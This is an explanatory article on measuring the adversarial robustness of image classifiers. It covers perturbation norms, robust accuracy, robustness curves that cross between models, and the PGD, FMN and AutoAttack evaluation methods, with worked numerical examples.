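# Measuring adversarial robustness across perturbation sizes, and testing models to their limits

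## Adversarial perturbations, norms and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen by search to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the early known instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. The topic grew into a large research field after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to find such changes for neural networks. Most of the work since then concerns image classifiers, and most results are a single percentage, the share of test images that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each image by up to a fixed amount. Readers can interpret that percentage only if they know how the researchers measured the amount and how hard they attacked.

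### Why the change had to be small

An image classifier is a function from pictures to labels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a network that takes a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one brightness value for each grey pixel or three (red, green and blue) for each colour pixel. The network turns this list into one score per class, the scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the answer. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 colour pixels, so each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers.

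An adversarial example is the perturbed picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrates one with a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes. Shifting the pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store changed the class that GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, assigned to the photograph.

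The perturbation has to be small because evaluators normally reuse the original picture's label instead of having a person label the altered one. This is valid only if the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, meaning that a competent human would still give the altered picture the same label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this as the assumption behind the usual definition. Without a limit on size, an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a ship, and the evaluator would mark the correct answer "ship" as an error.

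Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change can have an effect. The model multiplies each of its n input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker shifts every number by a tiny ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. If the average magnitude of a weight is m, the total rises by εmn. Each number changes by only ε, but the change in the total grows with n, which is in the thousands for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

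### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. Four norms are common in this field, and a small example shows how they differ.

An 8-bit image file stores each brightness as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. One level is 1/255 of the full range, so a change of 8/255 is eight levels, or about 3% of the distance from black to white. For example, a perturbation of a grey image might brighten one pixel by 1 level, darken a second by 4, brighten a third by 8 and leave the rest unchanged.

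| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many pixels changed | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | (1 + 4 + 8)/255 | 13/255 ≈ 0.051 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line distance | √(1 + 16 + 64)/255 | 9/255 ≈ 0.035 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | max(1, 4, 8)/255 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |

If δ is the list of changes, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are given by ‖δ‖p = (|δ1|^p + … + |δn|^p)^(1/p), with p equal to 1 and 2. The ℓ∞ norm is the limit of this formula as p goes to infinity. The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of nonzero entries in δ. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner instead count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs.

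A perturbation's size is meaningful only if the norm is specified. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 but an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 size of 0.5 could instead change a single value by half its full range. The ℓ∞ norm suits small changes across the whole image, and ℓ0 suits large changes to a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work suggesting that such norms approximate reasonably well how different two images look to a person, but they add that no measure does so perfectly and decline to judge which is best.

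### Threat models and robust accuracy

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In most of this literature, the attacker may make any change whose size under a stated norm is at most a budget, written ε. Other settings need different rules. For example, Carlini and colleagues note that a malware author can alter a program freely to get it past a detector, provided that the program still does its damage.

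Once the budget is fixed, the quantity of interest has an exact definition. Write f for the classifier, x for an image drawn from the test distribution and y for its correct label. Then

worst-case error(ε) = the probability that some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y,

and robust accuracy at ε is 1 minus this. An image counts in the model's favour only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change, so one successful perturbation is enough to lose it. At ε = 0 the only permitted change is no change, and robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy, usually called clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues also give a more general version, which replaces "right or wrong" with any measure of loss L and takes the average, over images, of the largest L that the attacker can cause within the budget.

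The methods available to an attacker depend on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's loss. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient once and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, or build an attack on a substitute model that may also work on the target. Black-box attacks can still be practical, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Most published robustness scores are based on white-box attacks, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand one who knows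 less.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on perturbed images with their correct labels, and keep generating new perturbations against the model as it improves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

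where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. The set of permitted δ has to be specified before training starts, and in practice this usually means picking one norm and one budget.

Adversarial training reduces errors on adversarial examples but doesn't eliminate them. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on these examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also considerably lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models, nearly all matched by the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images and fell an average of 7.59 percentage points short of their ordinary counterparts.

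### Why exact robust accuracy is usually out of reach

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because an image counts as correct only if the model classifies every permitted version of it correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels (eight up, eight down, or unchanged). That gives roughly 10^3780 permitted versions of one image, far too many to try. A general shortcut is also unlikely. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method keeps the amount of computation from growing extremely fast as the network gets larger.

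So researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists for that image, but an attack can also fail because the search missed one that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The gap can be very large. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, showing that the distilled networks had been almost wholly vulnerable from the start.

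Good modern attacks also miss some breakable cases, though fewer. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack with an established set of attacks under ℓ0 budgets, which let the attacker alter only a few pixels. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack broke 455 cases that the established set missed, and the established set broke 263 that the new attack missed. In papers, "robust accuracy" nearly always means accuracy under the attacks that someone tried.

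A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget alters the model's answer on a given image. Proof methods rely on approximations and fail on many images that are in fact safe, so the share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. According to Croce and colleagues, this bound is often very loose, especially when the developers did not train the model with certification in mind.

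Sometimes the two bounds nearly meet. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists one CIFAR-10 model with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. That leaves 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. But the model that allows this precise a measurement classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### The habit of scoring at one budget

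Each dataset has customary perturbation budgets. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ budgets for MNIST are 0.1 and 0.3. For CIFAR-10, researchers have used ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, of which 8/255 has become the standard, and the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The standard ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. Budgets are much larger for MNIST's digits than for the photographs because the digits are nearly pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that people read them easily even after large shifts in brightness.

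RobustBench has done much to settle these values. It scores models at 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet, using a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It lowers a model's score when anyone finds a stronger attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on its list gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and 0.0% at 8/255. The best model at that budget gets 73.71%, and 93.68% on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place.

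Some papers report higher numbers, which need careful interpretation. Bunzel gives the record as 75.28%, for a model called MeanSparse, but that is its score under AutoAttack alone. Further attacks lowered it to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the model second. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% at 8/255 for a model with random components. RobustBench does not admit such models, partly because their output for the same image can vary between runs, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change.

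Each of these scores measures robustness at a single perturbation budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. They also knew of no stated reasons for the customary budgets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses a single budget, comparing seventeen ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench only at 4/255.

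Croce and colleagues' claim that the customary thresholds are too small to change the true label seems only roughly right. In a small human study of images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original label. If that holds up, some of the "errors" at 8/255 are not errors, and the problem can only get worse at larger budgets.

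A model's score at one perturbation budget leaves open how to measure and interpret its accuracy as the permitted change grows from zero. It also leaves open whether evaluators should increase the change until the model fails or stop at a limit they state in advance.

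## The robustness curve, and how a single budget can mislead

The robustness curve plots a model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, starting from zero. A score at 8/255 is one point on this curve.

### From minimum distances to a curve

It is easiest to build the curve one image at a time. Each image has a minimum distance, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong. An attacker whose budget is below that distance can't break the image, and an attacker whose budget equals or exceeds it can. If the model already misclassifies the unaltered image, the minimum distance is zero. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore define the curve by counting:

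ρ(ε) = (number of test images with minimum distance greater than ε) / (number of test images).

The cumulative distribution function of the minimum distances, F(ε), is the share of images whose minimum distance is at most ε. The robustness curve, ρ(ε), is the share whose minimum distance is greater than ε, so ρ(ε) = 1 − F(ε).

The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. It falls more steeply where more images have minimum distances near that budget, and it is flat where none do. If robust accuracy falls from 60% at one budget to 45% at a larger one, then 15% of the images have minimum distances between the two.

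This is also why one score can mislead. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the share of images with minimum distances above 8/255. It doesn't show whether those distances are barely above 8/255 or far above it, or whether the images that failed did so at 1/255 or at 7/255.

### Where the curve came from

Security researchers drew such plots before neural networks dominated the field. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, tested eight spam filters, one for each combination of two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes. A simulated spammer could change up to a fixed number of words per message, either by adding words typical of legitimate mail or by disguising words typical of spam. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance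 declined at very different rates, reaching zero after 30 to 50 changed words. One filter, a logistic regression with 20,000 words, did best at every attack strength.

The curves in that case gave a clear winner, but in another experiment in the same paper they crossed. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a network intrusion detector, with the budget defined as the share of the training data that an attacker had planted. The setting that performed slightly better on clean training data fell behind once about 1% of the data was planted. The other setting's performance hardly changed until the planted share passed 30%.

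In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) plotted the share of malicious PDF files that a detector missed against the number of keywords an attacker could add, from 0 to 50. Linear detectors missed nearly all the files after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call these plots security evaluation curves and recommend them for any thorough test. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot's vision system uses a defence that rejects any image too unlike the training images. The defence helped only against small perturbations, and it reduced accuracy somewhat when there was no attack. An evaluator who tested only one small budget would have recommended it.

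The name "robustness curve" comes from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019). They plot error, 1 − ρ(ε), so their curves rise with ε instead of falling like the ones described here. They also define a "margin curve", which counts the images whose predicted label a perturbation can change, whether or not that label was correct. The margin curve starts at zero even for a poor classifier, so readers need to know which curve a plot shows.

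### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose a test set has five inputs. Classifier A has minimum distances of 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6, and classifier B has a minimum distance of 3 on all five. Both classify every unaltered input correctly.

| Budget ε | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

B looks perfect and A mediocre at ε = 2, but at ε = 4 B looks useless while A's score is unchanged. Both measurements are correct, though no single column of the table shows that A has two fragile inputs and three sturdy ones, while B has five of middling strength.

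Risse and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen in any pattern. For any two finite lists of positive budgets with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier has higher robust accuracy at every budget on the first list, and the second does at every budget on the second list.

The construction needs only a number line. The inputs of one class lie far to the left and those of the other far to the right, with a wide gap between them. One classifier places its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge, so both separate the classes perfectly. If the gap is wide enough, an attacker within the budgets of interest can move only left-hand inputs across the left boundary and only right-hand inputs across the right boundary. Each classifier's robustness curve then depends only on the positions of the inputs on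 its side of the gap, so whoever designs the data can shape the two curves independently.

Nine inputs are enough for the budgets 1, 2, 3 and 4. The boundaries are at −4 and +4. On the left, one input is 0.5 from the boundary, two are 2.5 away and two are 4.5 away. On the right, two are 1.5 away and two are 3.5 away.

| Budget ε | Boundary at −4 | Boundary at +4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 9 correct | 9 of 9 correct |
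| 2 | 8 of 9 correct | 7 of 9 correct |
| 3 | 6 of 9 correct | 7 of 9 correct |
| 4 | 6 of 9 correct | 5 of 9 correct |

The two models switch rank at each successive budget, and extending the result to a longer list of budgets only requires more inputs. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that the better model at one budget is also better at the next. But the data are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show how often the curves of real models cross.

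### Crossings among real models

The most familiar crossing of robustness curves lies between zero and the usual budget, where adversarially trained models overtake ordinary ones. Researchers generally call this a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that the models' ranking may simply change along the curve, with each model the most robust at a different budget. They consider conclusions drawn from a single budget misleading.

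Robustness curves also cross among models trained to be robust. Risse and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture but different training. They used ordinary training, adversarial training, certified training (which minimises a provable bound on the error) and two versions of margin training (which pushes the decision boundaries away from the data). The table converts their reported errors to robust accuracies and gives each model's rank in brackets.

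| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% (1) | 32% (3) | 8% (4) |
| Margin training with adversarial training | 58% (2) | 37% (2) | 16% (2) |
| Certified training | 57% (3) | 43% (1) | 27% (1) |
| Margin training for several norms | 46% (4) | 26% (4) | 9% (3) |
| Ordinary training | 40% (5) | 1% (5) | 0% (5) |

The three budgets each give a different order, and each is a value that researchers commonly use or would consider reasonable. The swap between third and fourth place at 8/255 comes from a difference of one percentage point and deserves little weight. The change at the top is much larger. Adversarial training leads certified training by 5 points at 1/255 and trails it by 19 at 8/255. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, and scored far below current models.

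Most papers of the time could not have revealed such a change. Of the 22 papers that Risse and colleagues reviewed, 12 used a single budget, five used a handful, and only five examined the whole range. Three of those last five were about randomised smoothing, a certification method that produces a guaranteed radius for each image anyway.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, had already found robustness curves that cross in a larger study of 16 defences and 15 attacks. Their clearest case is a pair of CIFAR-10 models trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, one with standard adversarial training and the other with a variant called TRADES. The standard model was more accurate on unaltered images, by 87.3% to 84.9%. At 8/255, under an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step many times, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead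 at a budget of 0.05, but the standard model led again at 0.15.

The order changed twice, and the usual summaries don't show the second change. Dong and colleagues also computed each model's median minimum distance, a common alternative to accuracy at a fixed budget. Under the same attack, the medians were 0.037 for TRADES and 0.030 for the standard model, so both measures favour TRADES. It is less clear how much the second change matters. A budget of 0.15 is nearly five times the one the models were trained for, and Dong and colleagues kept the number of attack steps fixed as the budget grew. The attack may therefore have been too weak at large budgets, which could explain part of the second change.

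Scionis and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, covering 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences on 1,000 images per dataset. They ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking across these budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, the top four models scored 53.9%, 53.8%, 53.0% and 51.3%, so a shift of two or three points could move a model two places. But some of the reversals were large. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a model trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations scored 71.1%, while one trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together scored 58.9%. At larger ℓ2 budgets, the second model overtook the first.

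In the same paper, however, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of defences under ℓ∞ that changed order beyond the reference budget. Both were ImageNet models, with scores of 53.9% and 45.2% at 4/255. If such crossings are that rare under the most popular norm, a leaderboard at one budget loses less information than the theorem suggests.

Their tables support this for CIFAR-10. Ranking the 20 defences by the area under their whole ℓ∞ curves, instead of by robust accuracy at 8/255, moves none of them by more than two places. Under ℓ2 the two rankings differ much more, and a model trained on ℓ1 perturbations rises from 14th at the customary budget to third by area. The likely reason is that many of the models were not trained for the ℓ2 test. Twelve of the 20 were trained on ℓ∞ perturbations alone, and only four on ℓ2 perturbations alone.

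However, the count of one pair probably understates the crossings under ℓ∞. The ImageNet model that leads at 4/255 ranks only fourth by area. Its curve must fall below those of the three higher-ranked models at some budget, because a curve that is higher at every budget also has the larger area. The tables don't show whether this happens below or above 4/255.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the usual score ranks models fairly reliably when the test uses the norm and roughly the budget they were trained for. It is a poor guide to robustness under other norms, and it becomes less reliable as the budget moves away from the standard one.

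### How training at one budget shapes the curve

Adversarial training uses perturbations only up to a chosen budget. If the training loss counted only right and wrong answers, it would be the same for an image with a minimum distance slightly above that budget as for one far above it. The actual loss also rewards confidence, which tends to increase the minimum distance of some images. But the objective doesn't require any robustness past the budget, and a model can have very little there.

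In one example, from *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained the same small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing images. He tested each version under ℓ∞ with a 20-step gradient attack and three random starts.

| Training budget | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
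| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The network trained at 0.1 has respectable robust accuracy at 0.1 but almost none at 0.2. For about 65% of the test images, the smallest adversarial perturbation for that network lies between those two budgets, compared with 7% for the network trained at 0.2. A published score at 0.1 would have separated the two by only 2.3 points, in favour of the network trained at 0.2. That network's greater robustness came with a loss of 1.6 points of clean accuracy.

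These results come from one small architecture on an easy dataset, so the exact figures won't carry over to larger models. But the collapse is large enough to show that two models with similar scores at one budget can differ greatly at the next.

Risse and colleagues noticed a subtler sign of the same thing in the ℓ∞ curves of models that combined margin training with adversarial training. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the training budget was 0.1, the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1. They suggest that the models may have overfitted to the chosen budget. Training might move the decision boundaries just far enough from the images to exceed the budget, which produces a good score without making the model behave much more like a person. They don't report a similar bend for the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models in the same plot, which were trained at 2/255 and 4/255.

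A bend alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because any successful training at 0.1 must raise minimum distances that would otherwise have been below 0.1, which flattens the curve up to that point. A steep drop immediately afterwards is more worrying, because it means that the images' minimum distances are clustered just above 0.1. As Risse and colleagues note, plotting the curve can't prevent this but can reveal it, whereas it can't be seen from a score at the training budget.

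### What the curve does not show

A robustness curve is specific to one norm. For linear classifiers this matters less than one might expect. Göpfert and colleagues derive the distance from an input x to the boundary of a linear classifier with weights w and offset b. In every norm it is |w·x + b| divided by a constant:

- under ℓ1, the largest weight, ignoring sign;
- under ℓ2, the ordinary length of the list of weights;
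- under ℓ∞, the sum of the weights, ignoring sign.

The numerator is the same for every norm, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. A comparison between two classifiers can still change, because each has its own weights and therefore its own stretch factors. Risse and colleagues construct two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can change with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues use a parabola as the boundary and place a few points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it, so the ℓ2 error jumps from zero to 100% at that budget. The same points lie at varying ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the parabola, so under those norms the error climbs in steps. Scionis and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 model with the largest area under its ℓ∞ curve ranked in the bottom half under each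 of the other three norms. An evaluator concerned about several kinds of perturbation therefore needs a curve for each.

The curve also doesn't show which images a model fails on. Two models with identical curves can fail on entirely different images, and one model's fragile images may all belong to one class while the other's are spread evenly across classes. Anyone who needs to know which images are at risk has to keep the minimum distance for each one.

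The curve also doesn't show how badly the model fails. The minimum distance marks where the answer first becomes wrong, and the model may be close to undecided there. Biggio and colleagues note that a defender can easily move the decision threshold slightly to stop attacks that only just cross the boundary. They therefore had their simulated attacker use the whole budget to make the detector as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Two models with the same curve can differ in how quickly their confidence in the wrong answer grows, and in whether that answer is harmless.

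Published curves, like single scores, are only as reliable as the attacks used to produce them. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the linear detectors because the gradient was nearly zero for most malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues also steered the search towards files that resembled legitimate ones, it got much further.

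Finally, the curve does not show which budgets matter. When two curves cross, the choice between the models depends on how large a change an attacker could realistically make and on whether the altered image still shows the same thing. Risse and colleagues want the curve to become the standard tool for comparing classifiers, but they accept that evaluators still need some way to tell a small perturbation from a large one, especially when the curves cross.

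## Estimating the curve with attacks

Researchers can't compute exact minimum distances for most neural networks, so they estimate the robustness curve by attacking the model. A fixed-budget attack searches perturbations within a budget ε for one that maximizes the model's loss. It tests whether the model misclassifies each image at that budget. This gives one point on the curve, so the evaluator must repeat the attack for every other point. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong. It returns one distance per image, and the sorted distances give the whole curve.

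*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes minimum-norm attacks as better suited to measuring robustness, because the evaluator can read off accuracy at any budget without running the attack again.

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, no search is necessary because the formula of Göpfert and colleagues gives the minimum distance exactly. The formula divides |w·x + b| by the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest amount by which a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. A perturbation of size ε can therefore change the score by at most ε times the dual norm, and the model's answer can flip once this amount reaches |w·x + b|, the score's distance from zero.

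Suppose an image has two pixels, both with brightness 0.7, and a classifier has weights 3 and 4 and an offset of −3.5. The score is 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.7 − 3.5 = 1.4, and the classifier is right as long as the score stays above zero.

| Norm limiting the attacker | Dual norm of the weights | Minimum distance | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.4/4 = 0.35 | darken the second pixel by 0.35 |
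| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.4/5 = 0.28 | darken the pixels by 0.168 and 0.224 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1.4/7 = 0.20 | darken both pixels by 0.20 |

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this formula into an attack on neural networks. The attack treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats from there until the network's answer changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was about a fifth the size of the fast gradient sign method's. But the attack is greedy, so it isn't guaranteed to end at the nearest point of a curved boundary.

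### Projected gradient descent

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues also used for adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
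2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and then perhaps start again from another random point.

In symbols, each step is

x_next = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))),

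where Π is the projection in step 4.

On the two-pixel image, with steps of 0.1 and a budget of 0.25, PGD lowers both pixels from 0.7 to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.4. The projection returns them to 0.45, where the score is −0.35 and the attack succeeds. With a budget of 0.15, the pixels stop at 0.55, where the score is still positive at 0.35, and the attack fails. The minimum distance therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.25.

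A neural network's loss has many local peaks, so PGD might easily stop at a poor one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture was roughly right for their own CIFAR-10 model, since later attacks only lowered its robust accuracy from about 47% to 44%. For many other defences, the same kind of attack greatly overestimated robustness.

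To get a curve from PGD, the evaluator has to search over budgets. Dong and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar search, which under ℓ∞ starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget until the attack succeeds. For an image that breaks at 5.3/255, the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. The search then tries 6/255, 5/255, 5.5/255 and so on, and after ten runs in total it places the distance between 5.25/255 and 5.3125/255.

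Those ten runs share a fixed amount of computation, so each is much shorter than a single full attack. The search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will succeed at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, but a real attack can fail at a large budget even if it succeeds at a smaller one.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation directly

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, adjusts the budget during a single run. It tracks the model's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means that the model is wrong. Each iteration first sets a radius, which plays the part of the budget:

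- If no perturbation has worked yet, FMN estimates the distance to the boundary with the linear formula, by dividing the margin by the dual norm of the gradient. It sets the radius to the current perturbation size plus this estimate.
- If the current perturbation makes the model wrong, FMN saves it if it is the smallest so far, and shrinks the radius by a fraction γ.
- If the model is right again after an earlier success, FMN widens the radius by the fraction γ.

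It then takes a gradient step that lowers the margin and projects the result back inside the radius and the valid pixel range.

On the two-pixel image the first estimate is 1.4/7 = 0.20, which is exact because the model is linear. With a neural network the first estimate is rough, and most of the accuracy comes from the later adjustments. Suppose FMN has found a working perturbation of size 0.040, and γ is 0.1. It tries a radius of 0.036. If that works too, it tries 0.0324, and if the model then classifies the image correctly, it raises the radius to about 0.0356. Both γ and the size of the gradient steps shrink over the run, so the perturbation moves along the boundary in smaller and smaller swings and settles at a locally closest point. A closer point may exist on another part of the boundary.

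### Why the estimate lies on or above the true curve

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget, so the estimated curve can't fall below the true curve. The distance an attack finds for an image is likewise an upper bound on the true minimum distance.

Evaluators can therefore combine attacks without making the estimate worse. If one attack breaks an image at 5/255 and another breaks it at 4/255, the true distance is at most 4/255. Taking the smallest distance for each image gives a curve that lies on or below the curve of every individual attack. It can be lower than all of them, because one attack may do better on some images and another on the rest.

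For the same reason, extra computation can only lower the curve, provided that the software keeps the best perturbation it finds. Cinà and colleagues note that many programs instead return the last perturbation, which may be worse than an earlier one. Splitting a fixed amount of computation among more restarts, however, shortens each restart and can raise the curve.

Scionis and colleagues use this to save effort when comparing models. Suppose an evaluator has already attacked an established model thoroughly. If an attack that takes little compute puts a new model's curve below the established model's at every budget, the evaluator can reject the new model early, because more attacks can only lower its curve further. This shortcut is slightly less conclusive than they suggest, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could still lower it below the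 new model's.

### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified several reasons why PGD can make weak models look strong. PGD uses a fixed step size, which each evaluator has to choose and which strongly affects the result. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, can also make the attack fail. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Finally, most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it, so the same flaw could defeat every attack they tried.

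Their Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically, starting at twice the budget and checking progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, but it leaves this ratio unchanged.

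AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The choice of loss alone can greatly change the measured accuracy. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the new loss.

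Another CIFAR-10 defence shows why the ensemble needs such different members. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031.

| Attack | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four, counting the worst case for each image | 18.50% |

FAB broke no images. The random search did best, even though it uses the least information. But out of 10,000 test images, it missed almost 200 that the other attacks broke.

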